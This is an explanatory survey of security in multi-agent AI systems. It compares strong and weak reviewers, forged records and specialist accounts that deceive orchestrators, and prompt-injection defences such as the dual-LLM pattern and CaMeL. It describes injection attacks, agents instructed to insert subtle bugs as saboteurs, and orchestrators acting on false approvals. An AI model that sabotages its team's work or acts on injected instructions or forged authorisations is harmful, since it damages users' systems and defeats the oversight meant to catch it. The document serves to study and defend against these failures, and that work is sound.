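Liu and colleagues used mediation analysis to test whether more capable reviewers make attacks more successful because their reports express more certainty. The method splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. Suppose each step up in capability raises the certainty of a reviewer's reports by 2 points on some scale, and each extra point of certainty raises attack success by 3 percentage points among reviewers of equal capability. The path through certainty then accounts for 2 × 3 = 6 percentage points per step. If attack success rises by 8 percentage points per step in total, certainty mediates 75% of the effect.

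This requires a way to score certainty. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025), a study of agents that label text together, used a list of 65 assertive expressions such as "undoubtedly" and a list of 70 hedges such as "perhaps". Counting these expressions is easy, but a confident refusal scores as highly as a confident approval, so a study of attacks would have to separate the two.

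Liu and colleagues analyzed 47,807 interactions in two datasets. The larger setting tested 14 sub-agents without the full system. There, certainty mediated 74% of the effect, and the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero under two methods of calculation. In the full system, with six sub-agents, the estimate was in the same direction, but this is a much weaker result.

The number of sub-agents matters more here than the number of interactions. Each sub-agent has one level of capability, so six of them provide only six points for estimating the effect of capability, however often each one runs. One of the two methods, the cluster bootstrap, tests how stable an estimate is by repeatedly drawing whole groups of observations at random, with repeats allowed. If each group is one sub-agent, an average draw from six contains only about four different sub-agents, compared with nine from fourteen,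 so a single unusual model can change the estimate considerably. This limitation matters because only the full system has an orchestrator that can mistake certainty for permission.

The 74% also describes an association, because nobody assigned certainty at random. An especially convincing ticket could make the reviewer both more certain and more likely to include details that persuade the orchestrator. The effect of those details would then be mistaken for an effect of certainty. Stronger models may also write longer or better organised reports. To rule out these explanations, researchers have to change a report's certainty and keep everything else the same.

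### Changing only the report

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) comes close to such an experiment. Hu gave eleven models a proposed action and a note about its authorisation, and asked them to approve or refuse the action. Each of the 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to company data, would be acceptable with real authorisation. One version of the note included another agent's claim that the action was authorised, but marked the claim as unverified. The other stated only that the action was authorised.

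Removing the marker and the attribution raised approval of risky actions from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B, and from 6% to over 98% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Six of the eleven models already approved most of the risky actions with the marker in place, so their approval rates had less room to rise. Hu varied the stated source and status of a claim rather than a reviewer's tone, but the result shows that a small change in a report can determine whether a model approves a risky action.

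The marker made models more cautious in general but not much better at telling good requests from bad ones. It also reduced Llama's approval rate for harmless requests from 70% to 40%.

A reviewer's doubts may also disappear before the orchestrator reads them. Hu passed marked notes through one model that summarised them and another that compressed them for storage, with no attacker involved. Three models that read the result approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions. With a better summariser, some wording about the missing verification survived 98% of the time, but the two models in that test approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summaries tended to state the authorisation first and move the caveat to the end, where it no longer clearly applied to the claim. Hu recommends storing the verification status as a separate field attached to the claim, so that no summary can drop it.

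In *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026), six agents handled successive steps of a simulated supply chain, and an auditor model read their reports to work out where a defect had entered. When none of the agents had named the right step, the auditor found it only 4.1% of the time, worse than a random guess among the five possible steps. When Arslan deleted the one clause in each report that said where the agent thought the defect had entered, and kept the agent's observations, the auditor found the right step 45.2% of the time.

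The same deletion did harm when an agent had named the right step, and lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. If w is the share of cases in which the agents' conclusions are wrong, the overall gain from removing them is

w × 41.2 − (1 − w) × 14.7 percentage points

which is positive once w exceeds about 26%. (Arslan's rounded gain is 41.2 points, slightly more than the difference between the rounded rates.) A company with reliable reviewers would lose accuracy on ordinary work by hiding their conclusions. But an attacker aims for exactly the cases in which the conclusion is wrong, so an average measured on ordinary work understates the benefit. One compromise is to let the orchestrator see conclusions for harmless changes and only observations for destructive ones.

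*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying trade-off, in which more trust between agents helps them complete tasks but also leaves them more exposed to exploitation. The paper proposes a system that grants short-lived permissions only when an agent has a high overall trust score and also meets specific prerequisites. In the database case, a confident report could count towards approval but would not replace the entry in the approvals log.

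### A strong reviewer and a weaker partner

Liu and colleagues' defence keeps the capable reviewer and adds a second one whose competence in the request's field differs from the first's. An account that persuades one reviewer because that reviewer understands the field may not persuade another that doesn't. When that happens, the orchestrator no longer receives a confident endorsement from every reviewer. The defence reduced attack success from 52.8% to 2.0% and had a negligible effect on harmless tasks.

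This is one of the most striking results in favour of mixing unequal agents, but there are three possible explanations for it. The reviewers may fail on different attacks, as the argument for diversity requires. Adding any second reviewer that can object may help. Or the partner may be so cautious that it would have stopped nearly all the attacks on its own.

Suppose the company adds a second copy of the same reviewer, an attack succeeds only if both copies approve it, and two approvals persuade the orchestrator at least as often as one. By Eckhardt and Lee's formula, the success rate would then be at least the square of the original rate, which is 0.528², or 27.9%. The second explanation, an extra veto, therefore can't account for a fall to 2.0% if the reviewers are identical, so the partner's own characteristics must matter.

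Caution and difference are harder to separate. For the pair to miss only 2.0% of attacks, the partner can miss only 3.8% of those that get past the first reviewer (2.0 / 52.8). Two very different partners could do this. The figures for the partner alone are invented for illustration.

| | Cautious partner | Complementary partner |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed with the first reviewer alone | 52.8% | 52.8% |
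| Attacks that succeed with the partner alone | 3.8% | 40% |
| Attacks that succeed against the pair | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The company could drop the expensive reviewer and be almost as secure if the partner is cautious, but it needs both if the partner is complementary, because either one alone would let through a large share of the attacks.

To separate the effect of the partner's caution from the effect of pairing different reviewers, researchers could run the same attacks and legitimate requests through the partner alone, two copies of the strong reviewer, two copies of the partner, and the mixed pair, using one rule for combining verdicts. If the partner alone does nearly as well as the mixed pair, most of the gain comes from caution. If the mixed pair beats both pairs of copies by a wide margin, the difference between the reviewers matters.

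A fair test should also include a single strong reviewer with a stricter standard. Dong, Yao and Dong (2026), in *MAVERICK*, argue that any single checker can miss fewer bad outputs only by rejecting more good ones. Checkers with different evidence and criteria can escape this trade-off, but the paper's proof assumes that their errors are independent once the case is fixed. Researchers should therefore adjust the single reviewer until it refuses as many legitimate requests as the pair does, then compare how many attacks each lets through.

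The negligible effect on harmless tasks is evidence that the partner doesn't simply refuse almost everything. But this result depends heavily on which harmless tasks were tested. A reviewer that distrusts any specialist explanation it can't follow would approve a request to correct a customer's address but refuse a real retention programme. Detecting this requires a test set with legitimate requests that resemble the attacks in subject and style.

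An attacker who knows about the pair would also write differently. If the partner resists because it doesn't understand technical language, the attacker can try a plain account that both reviewers can follow, or add a forged record that a weaker reader would probably believe. The 2.0% is good evidence that unequal reviewers help against the attacks Liu and colleagues used, but weaker evidence that they help against attacks designed for the pair.

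### A saboteur and a repairer on the same model

In *The Capability Paradox*, the capable sub-agent is honest but deceived. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that works against its own team. The agents solved 164 short programming problems in a fixed sequence. Three planned the program and a fourth, the engineer, wrote it. In half the runs, the engineer had instructions to insert subtle bugs that looked like honest mistakes.

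In one arrangement, the engineer's program was the final answer. In the other, a reviewing agent examined the program, and if it reported a problem, a repairing agent rewrote the code. The researchers used models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), which their names abbreviate as 27B. These are some of the shares of problems solved correctly:

| Model | Honest engineer, no repair | Saboteur, no repair | Saboteur, with review and repair |
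|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8B | 23.2% | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 84.1% | 81.7% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 91.5% | 70.7% | 92.1% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27B | 97.6% | 43.9% | 97.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 84.1% | 56.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 84.1% | 60.4% | 81.1% |

With the largest Qwen model, the saboteur lowered the team's score by 53.7 percentage points without repair and by 0.6 with it. The 0.6 points are one problem out of 164. The reviewer found the bug there too, but its report happened to include the phrase that the software used to recognise a clean review, so the software skipped the repair.

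McAllister and colleagues attribute both results to the same ability. A capable model follows a harmful instruction competently, and another copy of it is equally competent at finding and repairing the damage. Sabotaging the smallest models made little difference because they failed most problems anyway. Their low scores don't explain the whole trend, since the 4B Qwen model solved 84% of the problems and lost only 2.4 points.

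These results support giving one agent the separate job of checking, but they aren't evidence for using a different model to do it. Every agent in a run shared one model, so model diversity can't have caused the recovery, and the experiment can't show whether diversity would have added anything. The agents differed in their instructions. The reviewer was told to find mistakes, and both it and the repairer could read the actual code and the honest planners' designs.

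Among models with at least 9 billion parameters, sabotage survived review and repair in 19 cases, 17 of them on Gemma. The reviewer missed the bug in 7 of the 19, and the repairer failed to fix it in 11. In one of the misses, the reviewer worked through an example by hand and reported the correct output, but the program would have produced a wrong one. A different model might have caught the bug, but running the program on that example would also have exposed it.

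Sharing a model probably did little harm here because the bugs were deliberate. The engineer's model could usually solve the problem correctly, so the reviewer knew enough to recognise the bugs. Sharing a model matters more when the mistakes are honest. In *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning*, Alwani and Wang studied models that write both a mathematical solution and the checks for it. Errors in the solution carried over into the checks, and the false acceptance rate was 13.8% overall, rising from 1.4% on the easiest level of problems to 30.8% on the hardest. A reviewer that believes a ticket's false claim about a retention programme has also made an honest mistake, and a second copy that reads the same ticket may well repeat it.

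*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading an auditor's independence separately for its mandate, its model and its evidence, and using the lowest of the three as the overall grade. An auditor with a regulator's backing still scores zero if it runs on the same model as the agent it audits. By this rule the repair stage would also score zero, although it undid nearly all the sabotage on Qwen. The overall grade is a reasonable warning about errors the two agents might share, but a poor estimate of how many faults the auditor will find.

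The saboteur was also an easy opponent in some respects. It followed fixed instructions and did not adapt its bugs to what the reviewer had missed. The programs were short enough to read in one pass, and a subtle fault spread over many files would be harder to find. The planners were always honest, whereas a corrupted plan could mislead both the reviewer and the repairer.

### Capability scores and newer models

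"More capable" can mean several things, and builders cannot assume that a higher score makes a reviewer easier to deceive. McAllister and colleagues ordered models by size, but the 9B Qwen model solved more problems than the 27B Gemma model. The saboteur also did slightly less damage on the 27B Gemma model than on the 12B one. Even a good benchmark score combines knowledge, reasoning and obedience to instructions, which may affect security differently. A reviewer that understands a ticket better may accept more false accounts, while better reasoning may help it notice that no evidence supports them.

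Models differ in capability, but also in how their developers train them to refuse requests and how confidently they train them to write. With only seven sub-agent configurations, it is hard to tell whether an increase in attack success comes from capability or from other traits the stronger models share. A cleaner experiment would use the same model throughout and vary only how much relevant knowledge it receives.

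Other evidence suggests that stronger agents can make a system more secure. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), nine models examined records of research projects for signs of sabotage, and the models with higher scores on a general capability index did better. The study had only ten projects, and single projects affected the results. In the web-search tests by Chen, Ren and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini resisted far more attacks than the weaker GPT-5.4-nano. Wang and Mannby found that a weak sub-agent can make a strong orchestrator less secure.

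These results can all be true. A more capable auditor can make better use of the evidence in a full research record, but a reviewer that reads only the attacker's account may have nothing to check it against, however capable it is. If so, the paradox should be strongest when checking a claim requires information that is outside the text and that the orchestrator cannot look up. Liu and colleagues' figures do not establish this, but a builder could test it by giving the same strong reviewer access to independent records and measuring attack success again.

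The exact percentages may also not apply to the strongest models now in use. Liu and colleagues published in May 2026, so their trials can't include models released since. McAllister and colleagues tested nothing above 27 billion parameters, and they call the behaviour of much larger models the most pressing open question.

Some stronger models also tend to adopt other agents' conclusions. Arslan repeated the supply-chain test with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as auditors. When the agents on GPT-4.1 Mini had all named the wrong step, GPT-5 found the right one 5.0% of the time with their conclusions in the reports and 28.1% without them. Sonnet 5 improved from 13.5% to 52.5%. GPT-5 recovered less than the cheaper auditor in the main experiment, so a stronger model was not automatically more independent. Plausible professional framing also misleads larger models. According to a forum post, *A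 30-model benchmark on tool-use exfiltration under naturalistic prompt injection*, many of 30 models from nine developers sent a secret key to an attacker when a document described sending it as a routine internal procedure.

How a builder uses a strong model can matter as much as the choice of model. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) tested several auditing methods on the actions of coding agents, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the underlying model. The paper's own method caught 86% of the actions that should have been blocked and wrongly blocked 6–8% of the acceptable ones. The best competing method on the same model caught 44–47% and wrongly blocked 16–33%. With GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, the paper's method caught 89% of the bad actions in one of two sets of tests but only 68% in the other. A method that works well with one model therefore still needs to be tested with others.

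## When a weaker agent makes the system less secure

The database company may want a cheaper reviewer rather than a better one. Searching old documents takes a lot of computing, and Wang and Mannby note that a weaker model can often do it at a tenth of the price. The company could save money by having a cheap sub-agent read the files and a strong orchestrator decide based on its report. Wang and Mannby tested this arrangement and concluded that a multi-agent system is only as safe as its weakest agent. Their experiments show that the arrangement can be dangerous, but their conclusion is more general than their data support.

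### A forged record among genuine files

Each of Wang and Mannby's 180 tasks was a question about a fictional fact, such as which of two people had designed a device, so no model could have learned the answer in training. A genuine record in a store of files contained the answer, and Wang and Mannby added forgeries alongside it that supported the wrong answer. A careful reader could notice two flaws in every forgery: it was older than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked the catalogue line that all genuine records had. An attack succeeded if the system gave the forged answer to a question that it got right without the forgery.

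A "gloss" was a note from a supposed senior archivist claiming that people had misread the record. A "correction" was a notice that amended the record, and "volume" was a set of later sources that repeated the wrong answer. The "stacked" attack combined all three in five documents among 35 files.

In Claude Code, the strong model was Opus 5 and the weaker one Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. Wang and Mannby also wrote a simple agent program and tried several pairs of models in it. The table gives the number of wrong answers.

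| System and forgery | Strong model reads alone | Weaker model reads alone | Strong model relies on the weaker one's report | Strong model relies on a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, gloss | 1 of 180 | 22 of 180 | 20 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Claude Code, stacked | 1 of 180 | 136 of 180 | 75 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Codex, gloss | 0 of 180 | 58 of 180 | 44 of 180 | 1 of 180 |
| Own program, volume | 0 of 540 | not tested | 553 of 900 | 11 of 540 |

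Delegation alone doesn't explain the errors, because a copy of the strong model was an adequate reader. Weaker sub-agents also caused no errors in either product when the store contained no forgeries. But every equally strong sub-agent was a copy of the orchestrator's own model, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of using a weaker reader from the effect of using a different model.

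With the gloss, each system failed nearly as often as its weaker reader did alone. With the stacked forgeries, the system failed 42% of the time, while Haiku, its weaker reader, failed 76% of the time alone. The system and the weaker reader also failed on largely different facts. Of the 22 facts on which Haiku accepted the gloss when working alone, the system got only 5 wrong, but it got 15 wrong that Haiku had answered correctly. Much of this difference is probably chance, since two runs of the same test disagreed 13% of the time. A company can therefore estimate how often a weak reader will cause errors, but not predict which forgeries will cause them.

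Wang and Mannby describe the cheaper sub-agent as each product's default. Anthropic's documentation now gives a different default for Claude Code, whose built-in agent for searching files runs on the main conversation's model, except when that model is Fable, in which case the search may run on Opus. Relying on a single sub-agent's report does seem to be common, however. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) examined records of agent runs and found that in 53% of them, the orchestrator accepted one sub-agent's result without any cross-check.

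### Forgeries that also deceive the strong model

Wang and Mannby's main figure for strong models reading alone is two errors in 1,080 trials. It leaves out several forgeries that strong models often accepted:

| System and forgery | Strong model reads alone | Strong model relies on the weaker one's report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, correction | 31 of 180 | 128 of 180 |
| Claude Code, correction without the flaws | 175 of 180 | 173 of 180 |
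| Codex, correction | 172 of 180 | 180 of 180 |
| Codex, correction without the flaws | 180 of 180 | 180 of 180 |
| Codex, stacked | 99 of 180 | 122 of 180 |
| Own program, stacked | 27 of 180 | 149 of 180 |

A weaker reader reduces security mainly when a forgery has flaws that a careful reader would catch. When the forgery had no flaws, it hardly mattered which agent read it. An attacker who knows how the company dates and numbers its memos can avoid both flaws, and a strong reader would then add almost no protection.

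A strong model can also be vulnerable to one kind of forgery but not another. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the plain correction 172 times but never accepted the gloss. Both orchestrators did better on the stacked forgeries than on the correction alone, even though the stack included a correction. The extra files presumably gave them more chances to detect that something was missing.

The effect appears in several types of archive. In small tests with an issue tracker, a laboratory notebook and a set of company policies, strong models made no errors in 59 trials when they worked alone and 32 errors in 60 trials when they relied on weaker readers. The attack failed in a code repository, where a single search would expose a false claim.

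### What the handoff loses

Wang and Mannby could read the reports that Haiku sent to Opus in Claude Code. When Opus opened the stacked forgeries itself, it pointed out their doubtful origin in all 180 runs. Only 96 of Haiku's 180 reports mentioned it. Opus gave the wrong answer 64% of the time (54 of 84) when the report left out the warning, and still did so 22% of the time (21 of 96) even when the report included it. However, the warnings weren't randomly assigned, and with the gloss they made no clear difference, so missing warnings may not be the main cause of the wrong answers.

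The orchestrator also checked less when it delegated, taking an average of 3.2 steps with tools, compared with 6.3 when it read the store itself. Wang and Mannby suspect that an orchestrator that delegates can still check but no longer has occasion to. In Claude Code, however, they had removed the orchestrator's file tools to make it delegate, so it couldn't have opened the record. They propose a cleaner test in which the orchestrator still delegates but is either required to look at the original record once or forbidden from looking at it.

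Warnings can disappear even when the first reader understood them. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, started with reviewers that had correctly noticed a missing approval, then had models pass the finding on in summaries and plans. After several rounds of compression, 97% of the handoffs no longer presented the missing approval as a reason to stop. Many still mentioned it, in one case as a formality to complete later. Agents that read these compressed handoffs chose the forbidden action 32% of the time.

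In one set of tests by Sun and colleagues, agents that read a damaged handoff chose the forbidden action 81% of the time. Adding a description of the missing approval lowered this only to 73%, but the simplest repair, an explicit stop label, lowered it to zero.

Information can also get lost when one agent delegates to others. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build and improve AI agents, an orchestrator failed to pass on a detail its sub-agents needed in 29 of 292 builds, with no attacker involved. A single agent can also lose track of where a claim came from. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) describes coding agents that summarise their conversation when they run out of space and can then mistake text from an outside file for the user's own words. The surrounding software causes this, so a stronger model wouldn't necessarily help, but the software could check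 the summary against the user's stored messages.

### Repeating a corrupted agent's error

In a simulated experiment, Wang and Mannby had an attacker argue a worker agent into a wrong answer. The worker then wrote a report, and an aggregator answered the question from that report alone. They tried five models as aggregators, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, which the attacker had failed to persuade directly. The aggregator repeated the worker's error in 751 of the 757 trials in which the worker was wrong.

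The aggregators made these errors because they lacked evidence rather than judgement. An aggregator that has only one report has little reason to contradict it. When Wang and Mannby also gave the aggregators the original source, the errors fell to 0 of 780, although the attacker still deceived the workers as often as before.

A smaller test compared defences in a real coding product, with 40 trials of each. Without a defence, the system made 15 errors. It made 3 when the sub-agent had to quote the original record, 1 when the instructions only warned that the store might be unreliable, and none when the orchestrator had to read the record itself. Wang and Mannby conclude that suspicion is enough, but 40 trials can't establish this. One error in 40 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 13%, and three errors with up to 20%. These figures also don't show how often a suspicious agent would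 reject a genuine correction.

Sun and colleagues found something similar with damaged handoffs. An instruction to check for authorisation cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85% to 2%, but 95% of the handoffs were still damaged. Any later agent that read the same record without that instruction would be as vulnerable as before.

### A strong model in a weak position

An agent can also be a weak link because of what the system lets it see. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) tested five multi-agent designs on four sets of harmful tasks and prompt injections. Every agent used GPT-4o, so none was weaker than another, yet the results varied widely. On tasks that involved running harmful code, a single agent completed 62.5%, the Magentic-One design completed 84%, and a version of LangGraph without a central orchestrator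 completed 25%.

Arora and colleagues blame part of this on orchestrators that hand out work in tiny steps. A sub-agent that receives only an instruction to click a button can't tell that the clicks add up to a harassment campaign. The explanation is plausible, but their own figures give it weak support. On harmful web tasks, no agent objected in 66% of cases with Magentic-One, which hands out single steps, and in 30% with LangGraph, which hands out larger tasks. Most of that gap came from the planning stage, where LangGraph stopped 52% of the tasks and Magentic-One 3%. Of the tasks that got past planning, sub-agents stopped about a third in both designs. (LangGraph's planner had probably removed the most obvious ones, which would make its sub-agents' work harder.)

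In prompt-injection tests of OpenAI's agent framework, the planner refused or gave a warning in 58% of cases, but the system carried on anyway in three quarters of those. A careful agent can't protect the system when its refusals and warnings have no effect on what the other agents do.

Adding agents still often improved security. In 12 of the 19 comparisons for which Arora and colleagues give figures, the multi-agent system completed fewer harmful tasks than the single agent. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026), a study of attacks on trading agents, found that every multi-agent design it compared with a single agent had a lower attack success rate. However, *OMNI-LEAK* (2026), which measured leaks of private data, found that a model's security as a single agent generally did not predict its security in a multi-agent system.

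### Models with opposite weaknesses

Wang and Mannby also tested 18 models in simulations that put the evidence in the prompt, with no files to search. They measured how often each model gave up a correct answer because of a forged document, and how often because another agent simply asserted a wrong answer. Models that gave in less often to one tended to give in more often to the other (rank correlation −0.76).

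The models that trusted documents were mostly the newer, stronger ones. Claude Opus 5 accepted the forged document 91% of the time and never accepted the bare assertion, while Haiku 4.5 accepted the document 26% of the time and the assertion 28% of the time. This reverses the result from the file store, where Opus was much safer than Haiku. A strong model's advantage there seems to have come largely from being able to look things up.

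Strong orchestrators may trust bad reports partly because delegation presents them as a sub-agent's results. When Wang and Mannby gave models the same false report, word for word, the models accepted it 85% of the time when it was presented as a sub-agent's result but 46% of the time when it came as a message from a peer.

These opposite weaknesses are evidence for diversity, although the paper argues for the weakest link. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the forged document every time and never accepted the assertion. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model, accepted the document 9% of the time and the assertion 43% of the time. An attacker who picked the better method for each model would succeed 100% of the time against Sol and 43% against Flash. If both models had to approve, the attacker would succeed at most 9% of the time with either method, however correlated their failures were, because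 the pair can't fail more often than the better model for that method.

An attacker could respond by using both methods at once, with a document for Sol and an assertion for Flash, though Wang and Mannby did not test this combination. Weaker models' resistance may also be temporary. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a study of malicious instructions in tool descriptions, found that some smaller models escaped harm because they couldn't follow the attack's complicated steps. A simpler attack might succeed against them.

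### The only reader or an extra reviewer

Suppose the company's strong reviewer wrongly approves 2% of requests that come with a forged memo, and the weaker one wrongly approves 40%. For requests presented as a plausible specialist account, the strong reviewer's rate is 50% and the weaker one's is 10%. The table assumes that when only one reviewer reads a request, the orchestrator repeats that reviewer's report. It also assumes that the two reviewers' failures are independent within each type of attack.

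| Arrangement | Forged memo | Specialist account |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent reads alone | 2% | 50% |
| Weaker agent is the only reader | 40% | 10% |
| Both read the request, each with a veto | 0.8% | 5% |
| The same pair, if their failures overlap as much as possible | 2% | 10% |

Making the weaker agent the only reader multiplies the danger from forged memos by twenty. Adding it as a second reviewer cuts the danger by more than half, and can't increase it as long as the strong reviewer works as carefully as before. The weaker agent's position determines whether its mistakes replace the strong agent's judgement or matter only when the strong agent is wrong too. *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?* (2026) found that position also matters in ordinary work. When a weaker model replaced the members of a software team one at a time, replacing the engineer did by far the most damage.

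The column for the specialist account shows why the work on stronger reviewers seemed to point the other way. In the systems that Liu and colleagues attacked, the orchestrator also saw the request through the sub-agent's report, but weaker sub-agents were safer because the attack exploited specialist knowledge. "Weaker" therefore has to mean easier to deceive with the attack in question, which a general capability score doesn't measure. The company needs to test its reviewers on both kinds of request.

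The two reviewers should also give their verdicts separately. If the strong reviewer sees the weaker one's approval first, it may check less. The pair is then worse than the strong reviewer alone if the strong one fails on more than 5% of the memos the weaker one approved (40% × 5% = 2%).

The extra reviewer also has to see the original evidence. In another of Wang and Mannby's simulations, a supposed expert cited a source to Haiku 4.5. The model yielded in 112 of 180 trials when it couldn't see the original text, and in none when it could. If the company's second reviewer reads only the first one's summary, it can veto a decision but has little basis for an independent judgment.

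Letting an agent veto a decision is also safer than letting it substitute its own. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, had two small models review proposals about public policy. When the models could replace proposals freely, each changed 85 of 96 correct proposals to something worse. When the software allowed a replacement only after checking the reviewer's evidence that the proposal broke a rule, neither model made any of them worse. However, this restriction also blocked improvements to proposals that broke no rule.

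### A weaker agent in a discussion

When agents discuss a request, one that is neither the sole reader nor a reviewer with a veto can still persuade the others. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna et al., 2026), three agents solved problems separately, read each other's answers and revised their own. With three copies of Llama-3.1-70B working on hard mathematics problems, 89% of the changed answers ended up wrong. Replacing one copy with an honest agent on a different model lowered this to 35%, but the figure was 90% when the replacement was instructed to argue for a wrong answer.

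From these rates, Nilayam and colleagues calculate how likely the new agent must be to be hostile for adding it to do more harm than good. An honest agent brings a gain of 53.9 percentage points and a hostile one a loss of 0.9, so the break-even probability is 53.9 / (53.9 + 0.9), or 98%. The probability is much lower when calculated from final accuracy, which was 42% with three copies, 71% with the honest newcomer and 22% with the hostile one. That gives 29 / (29 + 20), or 59%. The first calculation makes the hostile agent look almost harmless because nearly all the changes were for the worse even before it joined.

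Some groups resist a bad member better than others. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams that ranked supplies for survival exercises performed only slightly worse when one member tried to sabotage the ranking. The teams tended to compromise, which diluted the saboteur's view just as it diluted an expert's.

Neither experiment shows what an honest but weaker agent would do at the database company. The newcomer in the mathematics test, gpt-oss-120b, was probably better at mathematics than the agents it joined. A weaker agent might raise a useful doubt, or it might believe the forged memo and argue for it as persistently as a saboteur would.

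## Unequal authority, tools and information

An agent fooled by a forged memo does less damage if it can't act on the memo. Even if all its agents run on one model, the database company can arrange this by giving them different tools and information. The best-known arrangement is privilege separation, in which one agent reads untrusted content but can't act, and another acts but never reads that content.

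### One agent reads and another acts

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) applied privilege separation to language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, and has no tools. The controller, an ordinary program, runs the tools and passes data between the two models.

Suppose a user requests a summary of the latest email. The privileged model has the controller fetch the email and store it under a label, then requests a summary of the text under that label. The quarantined model writes the summary, the controller stores it under a second label, and the privileged model has the controller display it. The privileged model directs the whole task without seeing any text from the email or the summary. Instructions hidden in the email may take over the quarantined model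 completely, but that model can only write a bad summary. Its output may go directly to the privileged model only if software can check it, for example when it must be one of a few fixed categories.

This protection works even if both models are copies of one model and share a flaw, because the text that triggers the flaw never reaches the copy with the tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses the pattern assuming that the attacker chooses the quarantined model's answers outright, so a proof of security under that assumption can't depend on which model is quarantined. Using two different models could still help if a programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged one.

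Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build and makes the assistant less pleasant to use, and a single leak of untrusted text defeats it. It also treats the user's input as trusted, so it fails if someone persuades the user to paste an attacker's text into the request.

### The confused deputy

An agent with little authority may still get a more powerful one to act for it. A confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority because a program with fewer rights has tricked it. In the database company, the deputy is the orchestrator, which has the password and may act on a sub-agent's false report of an approval. Wang and Mannby's simulations suggested that delegation may make a deputy easier to trick.

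The dual-model pattern leaves part of this problem unsolved. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, and the privileged model has the document sent to whatever address the label stands for. An attacker who can plant text in the notes can substitute a different address. Every step of the plan then runs as intended, but the attacker receives the document.

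In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this gap and designed a system called CaMeL to close it (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value to record where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from an untrusted value is also treated as untrusted. The interpreter checks a rule before every tool call. If the rule for sending documents requires a trusted recipient, an address from the meeting notes fails the check, and the interpreter can ask the user what to do. An injection can still change the value of a variable, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, but it can't give the privileged model instructions. In the database company, a tag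 could show that the word "approved" came from a ticket attachment rather than the security team's log.

Somebody has to write and maintain these rules, and users who must confirm too many exceptions start to confirm everything. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which describes a rival design with a formally verified interpreter, reports gaps in CaMeL's defences and finds that some kinds of task need less strict rules.

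A vague approval can also create a confused deputy. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, but the system records only that the agent may send one email. An injected instruction can use that one email to send private data before the reply goes out. Approving the exact text largely solves the problem, although an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data matched the reply. Each entry in the company's approvals log should therefore name the table and the exact change.

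### What each pattern gives up

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | What it guarantees | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results, so the results can't redirect it | Requests that the builder did not foresee |
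| Plan then execute | Content the agent reads can't add an action to its plan | Plans that depend on what the agent finds |
| Map-reduce | An isolated agent reads each document and returns, say, yes or no, so a malicious document affects only its own result | Tasks that require comparing documents freely |
| Dual model | The model with the tools never reads untrusted text | Decisions that require the planner to understand that text |
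| Code then execute | A program written in advance fixes every step | Improvisation when something unexpected happens |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer, so the prompt can't distort the answer | Answers that reflect details of the request |

These guarantees limit which actions an agent takes, but often not the content of those actions. An agent committed to emailing today's schedule to the boss will email only the boss, but a malicious calendar entry can change what the email says. Even a short list of permitted actions can be dangerous. An agent allowed only to search for and move files could move confidential ones to a public drive.

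The loss of usefulness depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss for an email assistant, because the sequence of actions rarely needs to depend on what an email contains. For an agent that answers questions from a database, they suggest letting generated code process the results so that no model reads them. But then the agent can't check whether the results answer the question.

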